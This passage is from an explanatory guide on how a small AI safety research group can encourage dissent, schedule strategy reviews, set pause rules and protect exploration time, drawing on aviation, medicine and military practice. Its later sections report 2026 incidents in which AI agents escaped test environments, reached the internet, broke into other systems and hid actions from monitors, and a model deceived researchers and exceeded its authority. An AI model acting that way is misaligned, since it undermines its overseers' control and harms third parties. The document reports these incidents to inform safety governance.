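- **Objections first.** The leader describes the problem and asks what could be wrong with the obvious answer before giving a view. "What would make Friday a mistake?" invites more than "Is everyone happy with Friday?"

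### Evidence from aviation

People who take crew resource management training like it and behave differently afterwards, at least for a while. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 evaluations. Participants rated the training 4 out of 5 on average, and it had large effects on their attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge. Many evaluations had too little data to calculate an effect, so the pooled result comes from the better-documented research.

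The analysis did not cover accidents, and the evidence about them is thin. O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012) studied US naval aviation in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*. They found that aviators knew the material and thought it useful, but found no good evidence that the training affected the rate of mishaps from 1997 to 2007. Serious accidents are rare and have many causes, so the study could have missed a real benefit, though probably not a large and obvious one.

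Crews also stay silent despite decades of training. For *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 airline crew members. Respondents said they had kept quiet in half of the situations where they could have spoken up. Their main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment, and pressure to keep the operation moving. First officers and pursers (the heads of the cabin crew) were silent most often. Reasons differed between groups, so Bienefeld and Grote recommend separate remedies for each. These figures depend on what people remembered and were willing to admit.

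In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed 172 cockpit transcripts from real accidents, containing 14,128 turns of conversation. Somebody had spoken up about a danger in all but two of the accidents. People are presumably more willing to risk annoying a captain when they think they may die, which would explain much of the gap between this result and the survey. The transcripts show that speaking up often isn't enough, but they can't show that it is useless, because they leave out every flight on which a warning worked and the aircraft landed safely. Noort and colleagues conclude that crews need to get better at listening.

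Researchers found that speaking up and listening changed during the years when airlines introduced the training, but only in cultures with low power distance, where people are less willing to accept inequality between superiors and subordinates. A course for juniors may achieve little in an organization where everyone defers to the director.

### Evidence from medicine

The results in hospitals are similar. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled evaluations from emergency and other acute care. The training improved knowledge and behaviour a good deal and attitudes slightly, but there was too little evidence that patients did better or that the effects lasted.

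Studies of training people to speak up have had mixed results. In 2009 May Pian-Smith and colleagues taught trainee anaesthetists the two-challenge rule between two simulated cases. In the second case, the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more clearly, but were no better at challenging nurses. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from having already done one simulation. In 2016 Daniel Raemer and colleagues ran a randomized trial with about seventy practising anaesthetists. Those who attended a workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation were no more likely to speak up during it than those who had not attended.

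Changing the leader's behaviour worked much better in one trial. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) assigned 55 medical students to assist at a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged them from speaking. When the surgeon made a deliberate mistake, 82% of the encouraged students spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged students. The trial compared a friendly surgeon with an unfriendly one, so it doesn't show how much encouragement would improve on a surgeon's ordinary behaviour. But a few sentences from the surgeon took far less time than a workshop, and a director can say something similar at the start of any meeting.

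### Psychological safety

The management scholar Amy Edmondson defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In the chapter *Dangerous Silence* of her book on the subject, she describes workplaces where people see something wrong but are afraid to report it.

Edmondson came to the idea in the 1990s, when she compared medication errors across hospital units. She expected the best teams to make the fewest errors, but their records showed more. She concluded that members of those teams were probably more willing to report errors. If a director hears no bad news for three months, staff may be withholding it.

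In 1999 Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Members of teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss errors, and teams that did these things performed better. This is a correlation, and success may also make people feel safe. The study does not show that managers can raise psychological safety at will, or that the people who then speak up will be right. Raemer's trial suggests that a lesson on speaking up may not be enough.

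### From the cockpit to a strategy dispute

Members of a cockpit crew face the same emergency and have instruments that can settle many disagreements. If the first officer says the fuel will last fourteen minutes, the captain can check the gauge, and everyone will know within fifteen minutes whether the estimate was right. Researchers who disagree about whether a project is worthwhile have no such instrument, and a director may also know things that a junior researcher doesn't.

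A strategy dispute therefore needs different rules for escalation. A first officer can reasonably take the controls after two ignored challenges, but a research group could not function if any member could take over the strategy after losing an argument twice. The American Hospital Association's *CUS* advises that everyone in an organization should recognize the alarm words. But if members called every disagreement a safety issue, the phrase would soon lose its meaning.

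The twelve researchers agree to say "this is a stop issue" in only two situations. One is a risk of serious harm that the group could not undo, such as publishing tests that explain how to draw out a dangerous ability. The other is a threat to something the group has put in writing, such as a kill criterion or a promise to a developer. Their decision journal includes two crude measures, the outside installation test on 26 March and the kill criterion on 30 April.

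On Monday 15 March, the director announces that the crude version must go to both developers on Friday, because a rival group is about to release its own suite. Over the weekend, the most junior member took five hours to install it on a clean computer. In the meeting, she says that Friday might be tight. The director agrees that it will be, and moves on.

So far she has only hinted, so he has not yet ignored a challenge. That afternoon, she tells him she is concerned the developers won't get the suite running, because it took her five hours and the target is one. She is uncomfortable because a busy engineer will probably try only once, so a bad first attempt could make the group miss the April milestone. She suggests waiting for the outside test on 26 March, which would still leave the developers five weeks, and asks whether he agrees.

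The director now has four things to do:

1. **Repeat the concern.** He says that she thinks a failed installation would cost more than a week's delay. She confirms it.
2. **Say what he knows that she doesn't.** One developer fixes its testing schedule on Monday 22 March and will not consider anything that arrives later.
3. **Decide, and give the reason.** He sends the suite to that developer on Friday with an offer that she will help install it by video call. The other developer gets it after the outside test.
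4. **Write it down.** The journal records her objection, his decision and the result that would show he was wrong, which is that the first developer gives up on the installation.

He may also keep the original deadline, since he has to answer her but doesn't have to agree. If he dismisses her concern with "we'll manage", she raises it once more and calls it a stop issue, since it threatens the April criterion. If he still won't answer, she takes it to a board member the group named in advance. Small organizations often leave out this step because the chain of command ends with the director. The board member can insist on a reasoned reply within two days but doesn't take over the project.

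The director's next actions will matter more than the script. If he leaves her out of the next planning meeting, eleven other people will notice. If he thanks her in front of them, even when she is wrong, the next person is more likely to speak. Officers on aircraft carriers did much the same when they did not punish a sailor for a halt that turned out to be a mistake.

The group should still appoint critics for its largest decisions, since a junior can challenge only what she happens to see.

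### Reporting channels at AI companies

Large AI companies can't rely on a conversation with the director, and they have formal channels for safety concerns. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024 and runs a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the officer in charge of the policy. Little public evidence exists about how often people use such channels or what happens to their reports, so outsiders can't judge how well the channels work.

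California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of this compulsory. The largest developers must let certain employees report dangers anonymously, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter. These duties to reply are similar to the listener's duty under the two-challenge rule, but they allow more time.

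The Act also forbids retaliation against those employees when they report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate. It covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may not be protected. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Older laws protect a wider range of people who report a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this point in an open letter in June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

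Often none of these laws will protect an employee who thinks that the company has chosen a poor research strategy or is releasing a model a month too early, so the company has to provide that protection itself.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees can also speak in public. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at companies building advanced AI models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The number later reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes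 the tools as preparation in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary, and the letter did not ask for an immediate one.

OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who later said developers might have to pace AI progress to give society time to adapt.

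Two employers quickly supported the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. OpenAI, whose chief scientist had also signed, issued a statement that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools.

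The signatories were disagreeing with how the industry and governments were handling AI, more than with their own managers. Signing a letter alongside a thousand colleagues and the chief executive takes less courage than telling him that his release date is wrong. The letter asked for international cooperation, which no employer could have granted in response to an internal report, so it isn't evidence that internal channels had failed.

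The endorsements did not commit either company to slow down by a particular date or at a particular capability level. Employees who want their employers to honor the letter could ask, through the internal channels, what result would make the company slow down and who would check for it.

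## Scheduled strategy reviews and pauses

People who doubt the whole strategy need an occasion to say so. A group can provide one by setting dates when everyone stops to ask whether the work still makes sense. Without a set date, busy people keep putting the review off because it is almost never the most urgent job of the day.

This happened to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Early in 2026 it tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter, but its second-quarter update came out in August. The group blames a rush to publish *AI 2040: Plan A* and an essay on regulation, as well as the time it took to improve its model. The delay probably did little harm, since the forecasts had moved only slightly, but the group could not have known that before doing the update.

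Dates also seem to prompt people to reconsider. In the 1980s the organizational researcher Connie Gersick followed eight project groups that had between a week and six months to finish their work. Each group settled on an approach almost at once, kept to it until about halfway through its time, and then changed it markedly. This happened whether the project lasted days or months, so the groups were apparently responding to the calendar more than to the state of the work. Eight groups are too few to establish a rule, but the twelve researchers choose 1 June 2027, the midpoint of the evaluation suite's six months, for their first quarterly review.

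### A military headquarters' battle rhythm

Military headquarters have to review current operations while planning the next ones. They do this through a battle rhythm, a routine cycle of meetings and staff work. In Joint Staff J7's *Joint Headquarters Organization, Staff Integration, and Battle Rhythm* (2019), trainers who observe US headquarters advise staff to build the cycle around the commander's decisions:

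1. Work out which decisions the commander will have to make.
2. Schedule a regular board, a meeting at which the commander can make several of them at once.
3. Put the working groups that supply the analysis before the board that needs it.
4. Fit everything around dates that the headquarters can't move, such as a call with its superiors.

If staff get the order wrong, a working group may finish its analysis after the board has met, and the decision has to wait.

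Most joint headquarters also set aside "white space", a part of every day with no meetings. Commanders need this time to think, rest, exercise and visit their units, and staff need it to do the work that the meetings are about. The trainers have seen working groups waste time because members were too busy to read the papers beforehand.

Meetings multiply when nobody controls them. Chiefs of staff usually watch the commander's own meetings closely but often neglect lower-level ones, so several take place at once and need the same lawyer or political adviser. The trainers call this "meeting fratricide". When one meeting overruns, the next starts late or without the people it needs. Units below the headquarters often suffer more from a crowded calendar than the headquarters does.

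Many headquarters require a charter, called a 7-minute drill, for every regular meeting. The name comes from a chief of staff who demanded that people be able to justify a meeting within seven minutes. The charter lists the meeting's purpose, what people must bring and what they will produce. A meeting that produces only general awareness may not belong on the calendar. A headquarters might have charters for more than 100 groups but run only 30 or 40 at a time.

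Joint Staff J7 relies on what its trainers have seen and gives no figures, so it can't show that a good battle rhythm leads to better decisions. A fixed cycle can also be too slow. In a fast-moving battle, a division commander may need a plan now when the next working group is three hours away and the written order isn't due for another 14 hours. The trainers agree that the cycle must adapt to unplanned events. When a crisis takes the commander away, a deputy often runs the regular meetings so that other work continues.

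Twelve researchers need far fewer meetings than a headquarters, but they can still plan their meetings around the decisions they expect to make and ask what each regular meeting produces.

### An agenda for the quarterly review

A week before the review, each member spends 20 minutes writing down which projects they would choose if the group were starting today. They do this privately so that they don't simply adopt the director's answer. The meeting takes just over three hours.

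| Minutes | Question | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Which assumptions have changed? | Rereads the decision journal and the red team's ratings, and marks each assumption as holding, changed or still unknown |
| 60 | What would we choose if we were starting today? | Compares the private answers, counting only the work that remains |
| 45 | What should we stop? | Hears one proposal from each member for a project, meeting or report to end |
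| 30 | Who will do what, and by when? | Gives each change an owner and a date, and fixes the date of the next review |

With the preparation, this takes 43 hours of the group's time, less than 1% of the quarter.

Suppose the suite met its kill criterion in April. By June, the group may find that another assumption has weakened. It had assumed, with a caveat, that developers test each model for several weeks. If a second developer has now released a model after only nine days of testing, the builders need a short version of the suite that runs overnight.

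To decide whether they would still choose the suite, the members use their earlier estimate that a good one is worth 100 person-months of other work. They should continue if its chance of success, multiplied by 100, is greater than the number of person-months left. At the start, the chance had to be above 24%. On 1 June, with 12 person-months left, it has to be above 12%, and a month before the end it will have to be above 4%. Late in a project, people who want to finish are often right, because little work remains.

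These thresholds assume that the builders' time would be worth no more elsewhere. If a developer offered them work worth three times the labour it took, and the offer could not wait until September, the threshold on 1 June would rise to 36%. The group would probably miss this if it asked only whether the suite was going well.

The agenda has a separate question about what to stop because people tend to overlook that option. In 2021, Gabrielle Adams and colleagues asked people to strengthen a Lego structure that was cheapest to fix by removing a piece. Only 41% did so, compared with 61% of those who were reminded that removing pieces was free. Meetings are a good place to start. A weekly one-hour meeting of all twelve members takes 156 person-hours a quarter, more than three times as many as the review.

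### Calendar reviews and event triggers

A scheduled review takes place even if nobody has noticed a problem or wants to raise one. Its main weakness is delay. If reviews are three months apart, bad news that arrives on a random day waits an average of six weeks for review, and in that time four builders do six person-months of work.

A review triggered by an event can happen within days, but somebody has to notice the event and persuade busy colleagues that it matters. A group that relies only on these reviews will also miss gradual change. If each new model scores two points higher on the test suite than the last, no single release will seem to justify a meeting, but after a year the tests may be useless.

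Most organizations should hold reviews on a schedule and also when circumstances change. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, and it assesses the whole framework at least once a year. It must also revise a report when further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration makes the model riskier.

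The twelve researchers agree on three events that would bring the discussion of the suite forward to within a week:

- A developer withdraws from the trial.
- Another group releases tests for the same dangers.
- A new model gets more than 90% of the questions right.

The rest of the agenda stays on its usual date. Otherwise every piece of bad news about one project would interrupt all the others.

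Reviews can also do harm if they put every past decision in doubt, and the group could debate for months like Eisenhardt's slow companies. To prevent this, the group reopens a decision only if an assumption in the journal has changed, a forecast has failed or a clearly better option has appeared. The member who wants to reopen it explains the reason in writing the day before the review, and the group takes up at most two decisions. Members who have none of these reasons but still dislike a decision can add their objection to the journal.

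This rule could shut out someone who has no new fact but has found a mistake in the original reasoning. The group therefore lets the outside red teamer reopen one decision per review on those grounds.

### Reviews of forecasts and strategy in AI safety

The AI Futures Project's regular updates show how much a forecast can change between reviews. The main forecast is the arrival date of an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Over the first two updates of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved earlier by about two years, and the forecasts moved again in November. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first change partly to a new version of METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete.

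The first two revisions came largely from better measurements and methods, while the last responded to evidence that AI research had sped up. All three moved the forecast earlier. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly to new evidence. Three revisions are only weak evidence of this, because even if each had been equally likely to go either way, there would have been a one-in-four chance of all three going the same way.

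An updated forecast leads to a better strategy only if somebody asks what to do differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety research groups, has revised its strategy publicly. In December 2020 it reported that research it had begun in 2017 had made too little progress and that it would look for other approaches. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected researchers to learn how to make AI safe in time. Even people who dispute that judgment can see which assumption the institute gave up and what it changed as a result.

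In April 2026 a researcher who had helped to propose the first responsible scaling policies reviewed the whole field's strategy in a series of short essays. One essay set out the field's plan as the researcher had understood it in 2024. The next gave five reasons for greater pessimism:

- Companies had weakened their voluntary safety commitments, including Anthropic with its pause pledge.
- AI was advancing fast enough that nobody could rule out nearly complete automation of coding by 2028.
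- The most ambitious technical research, such as attempts to understand fully how models work, had mostly not paid off.
- Anthropic had come to employ most of the field's talent, so a mistake by one company could mislead much of the field.
- The US government had become openly hostile to work on AI safety.

The researcher still concluded that the field had not already lost.

The evidence for these reasons varies. Anyone can check the change in Anthropic's policy by comparing the old and new texts. The claim about talent came without figures. Commenters disputed the related claim that the field hardly existed outside Anthropic, and one thought it might be true of technical research but not of policy, forecasting or work on public opinion.

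The researcher also described the 2024 plan from memory two years later, so hindsight may have changed the account. The original proposal for responsible scaling policies is a better record of one part of the plan. Under it, companies would halt development if tests revealed dangerous abilities and continue if the worries proved exaggerated. Later in 2026, two companies did halt some of their work, though mostly without a restart condition that outsiders could check.

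### The US Navy's operational pause

In an operational pause, an organization deliberately stops normal work to find and fix a problem before resuming. On 17 June 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. On 21 August the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. These were the third and fourth serious accidents involving US Navy ships in the western Pacific that year.

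On the day of the second collision, the head of the Navy, Admiral John Richardson, ordered an operational pause across the whole fleet. Within about a week, commanders had to stop for a day or two and go over safety, teamwork and basic seamanship with their crews. He also ordered a much longer review of the causes.

That review and several others found problems that no crew could fix in two days. The US Government Accountability Office told Congress in September that 37% of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June. This was more than five times the share it had reported in 2015, when it warned that these ships sailed so often that they had little time for training. The Navy's own review found that commanders had repeatedly accepted the risk of sending out crews who had not finished training. Rochlin and colleagues had described much the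 same "can-do" attitude in the 1980s.

The NTSB blamed the *McCain* collision on the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate bridge procedures. The ship's touchscreen controls had also confused sailors. The Navy decided in 2019 to return to physical throttles on ships of this type. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office found that crews were still tired and understaffed.

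The pause may have prevented another accident that August by letting tired crews review the basics, though nobody can measure this. If the Navy had done nothing beyond the two-day pause, it would have sent the same crews back to sea with the same controls and expired certifications.

### The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped several kinds of work in the second half of 2026. The table follows their statements and press reports.

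| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August |
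| Anthropic, disclosed on 31 August | Its models had taken unauthorized actions during cyber tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Most of the work had resumed by 1 September |
| OpenAI, September | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
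| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model had exceeded its authority in internal tests | A release planned for October | Permanent for this version | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

OpenAI had part of a rule in place before August. Its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risks of any model that reached the Critical level, during development as well as before release. An internal advisory group would recommend what to do, and the company's leaders could accept or reject its advice.

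OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company defined stricter security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack and approved each kind of work separately before it resumed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety framework at the same time. OpenAI wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour from smaller runs before it went ahead with the largest one, but did not say how much would be enough. It restarted the largest run ten days after the announcement.

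OpenAI's new monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because pausing is the default when the teams are unsure, nobody has to persuade the others to stop.

Anthropic's suspension followed tests in which it had switched off its models' usual cyber safeguards. In one case, an error in an outside company's test environment gave a model access to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April, and it cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. It resumed most of the suspended work under new safeguards but does not appear to have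 published conditions for restarting beforehand. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed predictable pacing that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

OpenAI's September pause suggests that the August work had left gaps. The company said it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It then had teams of AI agents attack its own research environment. According to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting training. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

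That would have been a reasonable restart condition if OpenAI had published it before the tests and defined "trivially". Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this.

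Outsiders could not fully check the repairs either. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access until its safeguards improve enough to justify more access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not said what improvement that would take.

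OpenAI decided to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra during the September pause. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short or how much better GPT-6.2 is.

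OpenAI has since made such decisions more regular. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

None of the four halts seems to have started with a complete public restart condition. OpenAI could not have listed in August the flaws that its agents would find in September, but a company can decide in advance how it will test its repairs, what result will be good enough and who will check. Being strict about this is easier before the pause, since every further day of a halt delays research and gives competitors time to catch up.

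### A pause rule for the research group

The twelve researchers write a rule in case one of their tests teaches people how to draw out a dangerous ability, which is the most dangerous mistake they can foresee.

| Part | What the group agrees |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any member believes that a test the group has shared could do this |
| Scope | The group stops sharing the suite and asks developers to stop using that test, while the builders continue with other work |
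| Condition for resuming | A specialist from outside the group reads all 15 tests and finds none that adds to what is already public |
| Checker | The red teamer from another organization |
| Time limit | If the specialist has not finished within two weeks, the pause continues and the group meets to decide what to do |

The time limit keeps the group from drifting back to work because everyone is tired of waiting. Before sharing resumes, the group also lists the causes it could not fix during the pause, with an owner and a date for each. If the dangerous test got through because nobody had time to read it, the group would have to both remove that test and give someone the hours to read the next one.

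## Protecting time for exploration

A quarterly review can only compare projects that somebody has thought of. If all twelve researchers spend every hour on the current plan, they will reach the June review with the same options they had in March. They need some hours for questions outside the plan, and those hours are usually the first to be cut when a deadline approaches.

### Why organizations stop exploring

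*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gives the best-known explanation of why organizations need both exploration, the search for new possibilities, and exploitation, the use and refinement of what they already know. An organization that only explores ends up with many half-developed ideas and no real skill at any of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre method.

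March argued that organizations drift towards exploitation because its returns are sooner, more certain and closer to the people who did the work. A builder who writes another test has something to show by Friday, but one who asks whether models behave differently when they recognize a test may have nothing to show for a month. The drift also reinforces itself, because practice makes a team better at familiar work, so the team gets better results from that work and does more of it. Eventually the team may be so good at an inferior method that a better one, which it would have to learn from scratch, seems worse.

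March also simulated an organization of 50 people with beliefs about 30 facts. In each round, people adopted parts of the organization's official view, while the official view moved towards the beliefs of members whose beliefs were more accurate. When members adopted the official view quickly, they agreed sooner but shared more errors. The organization ended up knowing more when they adopted it slowly, because it could learn only from people who still disagreed with the official view.

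The basic simulation had no deadline, and its facts never changed, so it can't show how much a group in a hurry should explore. It does suggest asking new members in their first week what they think of the strategy, before they absorb everyone else's opinion.

### Percentage time, whole weeks and separate staff

The most famous way to protect time for exploration is to reserve a share of each week for it. The manufacturer 3M has long encouraged its technical staff to spend about 15% of their time on their own ideas. Art Fry used some of that time to develop the Post-it note from a weak adhesive that a colleague had discovered years earlier. Little public data exists on how much of this time 3M's staff use, and one successful product can't show that the scheme pays for itself.

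Google's founders told prospective shareholders in 2004 that they encouraged employees to spend 20% of their time on whatever the employees thought would most benefit the company. Laszlo Bock, who ran Google's personnel department, later wrote that use of the 20% time had risen and fallen over the years and was about 10% when the company last measured it. Marissa Mayer, a former Google executive, called it "120% time" because people did it on top of their normal jobs. Gmail's creator, Paul Buchheit, has said that Gmail was an official assignment from the start, although it is often listed among the scheme's successes.

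Some software companies set aside whole weeks for exploration instead. When everyone stops normal work at the same time, nobody has to refuse a colleague's request to explore. The evidence that these weeks help is mostly anecdotal.

An organization can also assign exploration to separate staff. In the 1970s Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto developed much of what became the modern personal computer. Xerox profited from the centre's laser printer but made little money from the computer work. Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman studied 35 attempts at major innovations and reported in 2004 that more than 90% succeeded when a separate unit did the work and senior managers tied it closely to the rest of the company. Only a quarter of the attempts made inside existing departments succeeded. The sample is small, and managers may have given the most promising ideas their own units.

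| Method | What it suits | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A share of each week | Reading, small tests, experiments that run for days unattended | Urgent work takes the day, or people explore in their evenings |
| Whole weeks | Questions that need several days of concentration | Nobody follows up when normal work resumes |
| Separate staff | Long projects that need their own skills | The rest of the organization ignores the results |
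| Sabbaticals | Rest, and a change of surroundings | The benefits fade after the person returns |

A group of twelve could make one person its separate staff, but it would then depend on that person's curiosity alone.

### The Howard Hughes comparison

The best evidence on freedom to explore comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares scientists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organization, typically appoints a scientist for five years and lets them change direction freely. Its first review is lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of funding while they look for other support. The usual grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project and is hard to renew after a failure.

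Such grants can discourage work like Mario Capecchi's. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. But scientists who ignored their reviewers and failed don't become famous for it, so we can't estimate the odds of success from his story.

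Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in the same fields but still needed ordinary grants. They left out 49 people who had no good counterpart in the other group. Among the remaining prizewinners, they gave the most weight to those most like the Hughes scientists in career age, gender, degree, type of laboratory, earlier funding and earlier highly cited papers. They then estimated how much the appointment had changed each kind of output.

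| Papers | Effect of a Hughes appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Among the 5% most cited in the field that year | 55% more |
| Among the 1% most cited | 97% more |
| Cited less than anything the scientist had published before the appointment | 35% more |

The last row suggests that the Hughes scientists took more risks, which would be harder to explain if the institute had merely picked people who were about to succeed. But they published more papers of every kind, so each paper may have been little more likely to flop. After their appointments, they also worked on newer topics, returned to their old ones less often and were cited by a wider range of journals, which is better evidence of exploration.

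The two groups published at about the same rate for three years, and the Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five.

The comparison has serious limits. The appointments were not random, and the judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The Hughes scientists also had more money and received detailed criticism from leading scientists, so their results can't be credited to freedom alone. Per dollar, they did not publish more papers. They were also all exceptional before their appointments, so it is risky to expect the same results from an average researcher.

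A small group can't offer anyone five years, but it can copy the order of the reviews. The institute ended about 16% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the rest after the second. A scientist's output clearly affected the decision only at the second review. A research director could ask at the first check what someone has tried, and wait until the second to ask what came of it.

### What a sabbatical restores

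Universities offer sabbaticals partly so that academics can begin new research, but the best study of them measured well-being. *Sabbatical Leave* (Davidson, Eden and colleagues, 2010) followed 129 academics on sabbatical in Israel, New Zealand and the United States. Each was matched with a colleague of the same rank, seniority, sex and department who was not on leave. Both groups answered questionnaires before the sabbatical, halfway through it and midway through the next semester. The table gives their average scores, and higher numbers mean more burnout or stress.

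| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout, on sabbatical | 2.36 | 1.28 | 2.17 |
| Burnout, colleagues at work | 2.30 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Stress, on sabbatical | 2.78 | 1.90 | 2.60 |
| Stress, colleagues at work | 2.75 | 2.76 | 2.82 |

Burnout fell by nearly half during the leave but was almost back to its old level a few months after it ended. Positive mood and life satisfaction also rose and then fell back. Only stress stayed significantly lower for the group as a whole, though about four-fifths of that improvement had also disappeared. People who had detached from their usual work kept more of the benefit.

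Davidson and colleagues invited academics on sabbatical to take part, but only about one in six completed all three questionnaires, so the results may not be typical. They suggest that a long break is a poor remedy for an exhausting job, because the exhaustion returns when people go back to work. The study doesn't show whether anyone came back with better ideas.

### Google DeepMind's time-box rule

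Researchers who have time to explore can still waste it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in 2025, now gives exploration a time-box, a fixed period after which researchers must justify continuing. The team's advice amounts to this procedure:

1. Choose a setting that looks useful for several reasons, such as deception by a model already in public use. Little-studied settings are better, because easy discoveries remain. The team is wary of tiny or artificial models, whose quirks may not appear in advanced ones.
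2. Fix the length of the exploration before starting. The team aims for two weeks, which it calls ambitious, and allows more when experiments are slow.
3. Follow your curiosity, without worrying yet about how to prove anything.
4. Stop at least once every few days to ask what the main idea is, which threads look promising and whether you are in a rabbit hole.
5. At the end, look for an objective test of what you think you have learned. It can be as simple as predicting what a particular change will do to a model's behaviour.
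6. Discuss the result with someone outside the project.
7. If you have found no test but want to continue, set a second fixed period. Don't extend again after that.

Two researchers the team supervised worked in roughly this way. They compared a model trained to reason at length with the ordinary model it came from, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. Given that opening, the ordinary model could reconsider fairly well. The researchers guessed that it could backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the ordinary model write and used the reasoning model only to trigger backtracking. The combination recovered much of the reasoning model's performance.

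They thought of this test after they had the idea, which the rule allows. This makes exploration possible, but it also lets people choose a test they expect to pass. The outsider in step six can ask what result would have counted against the idea.

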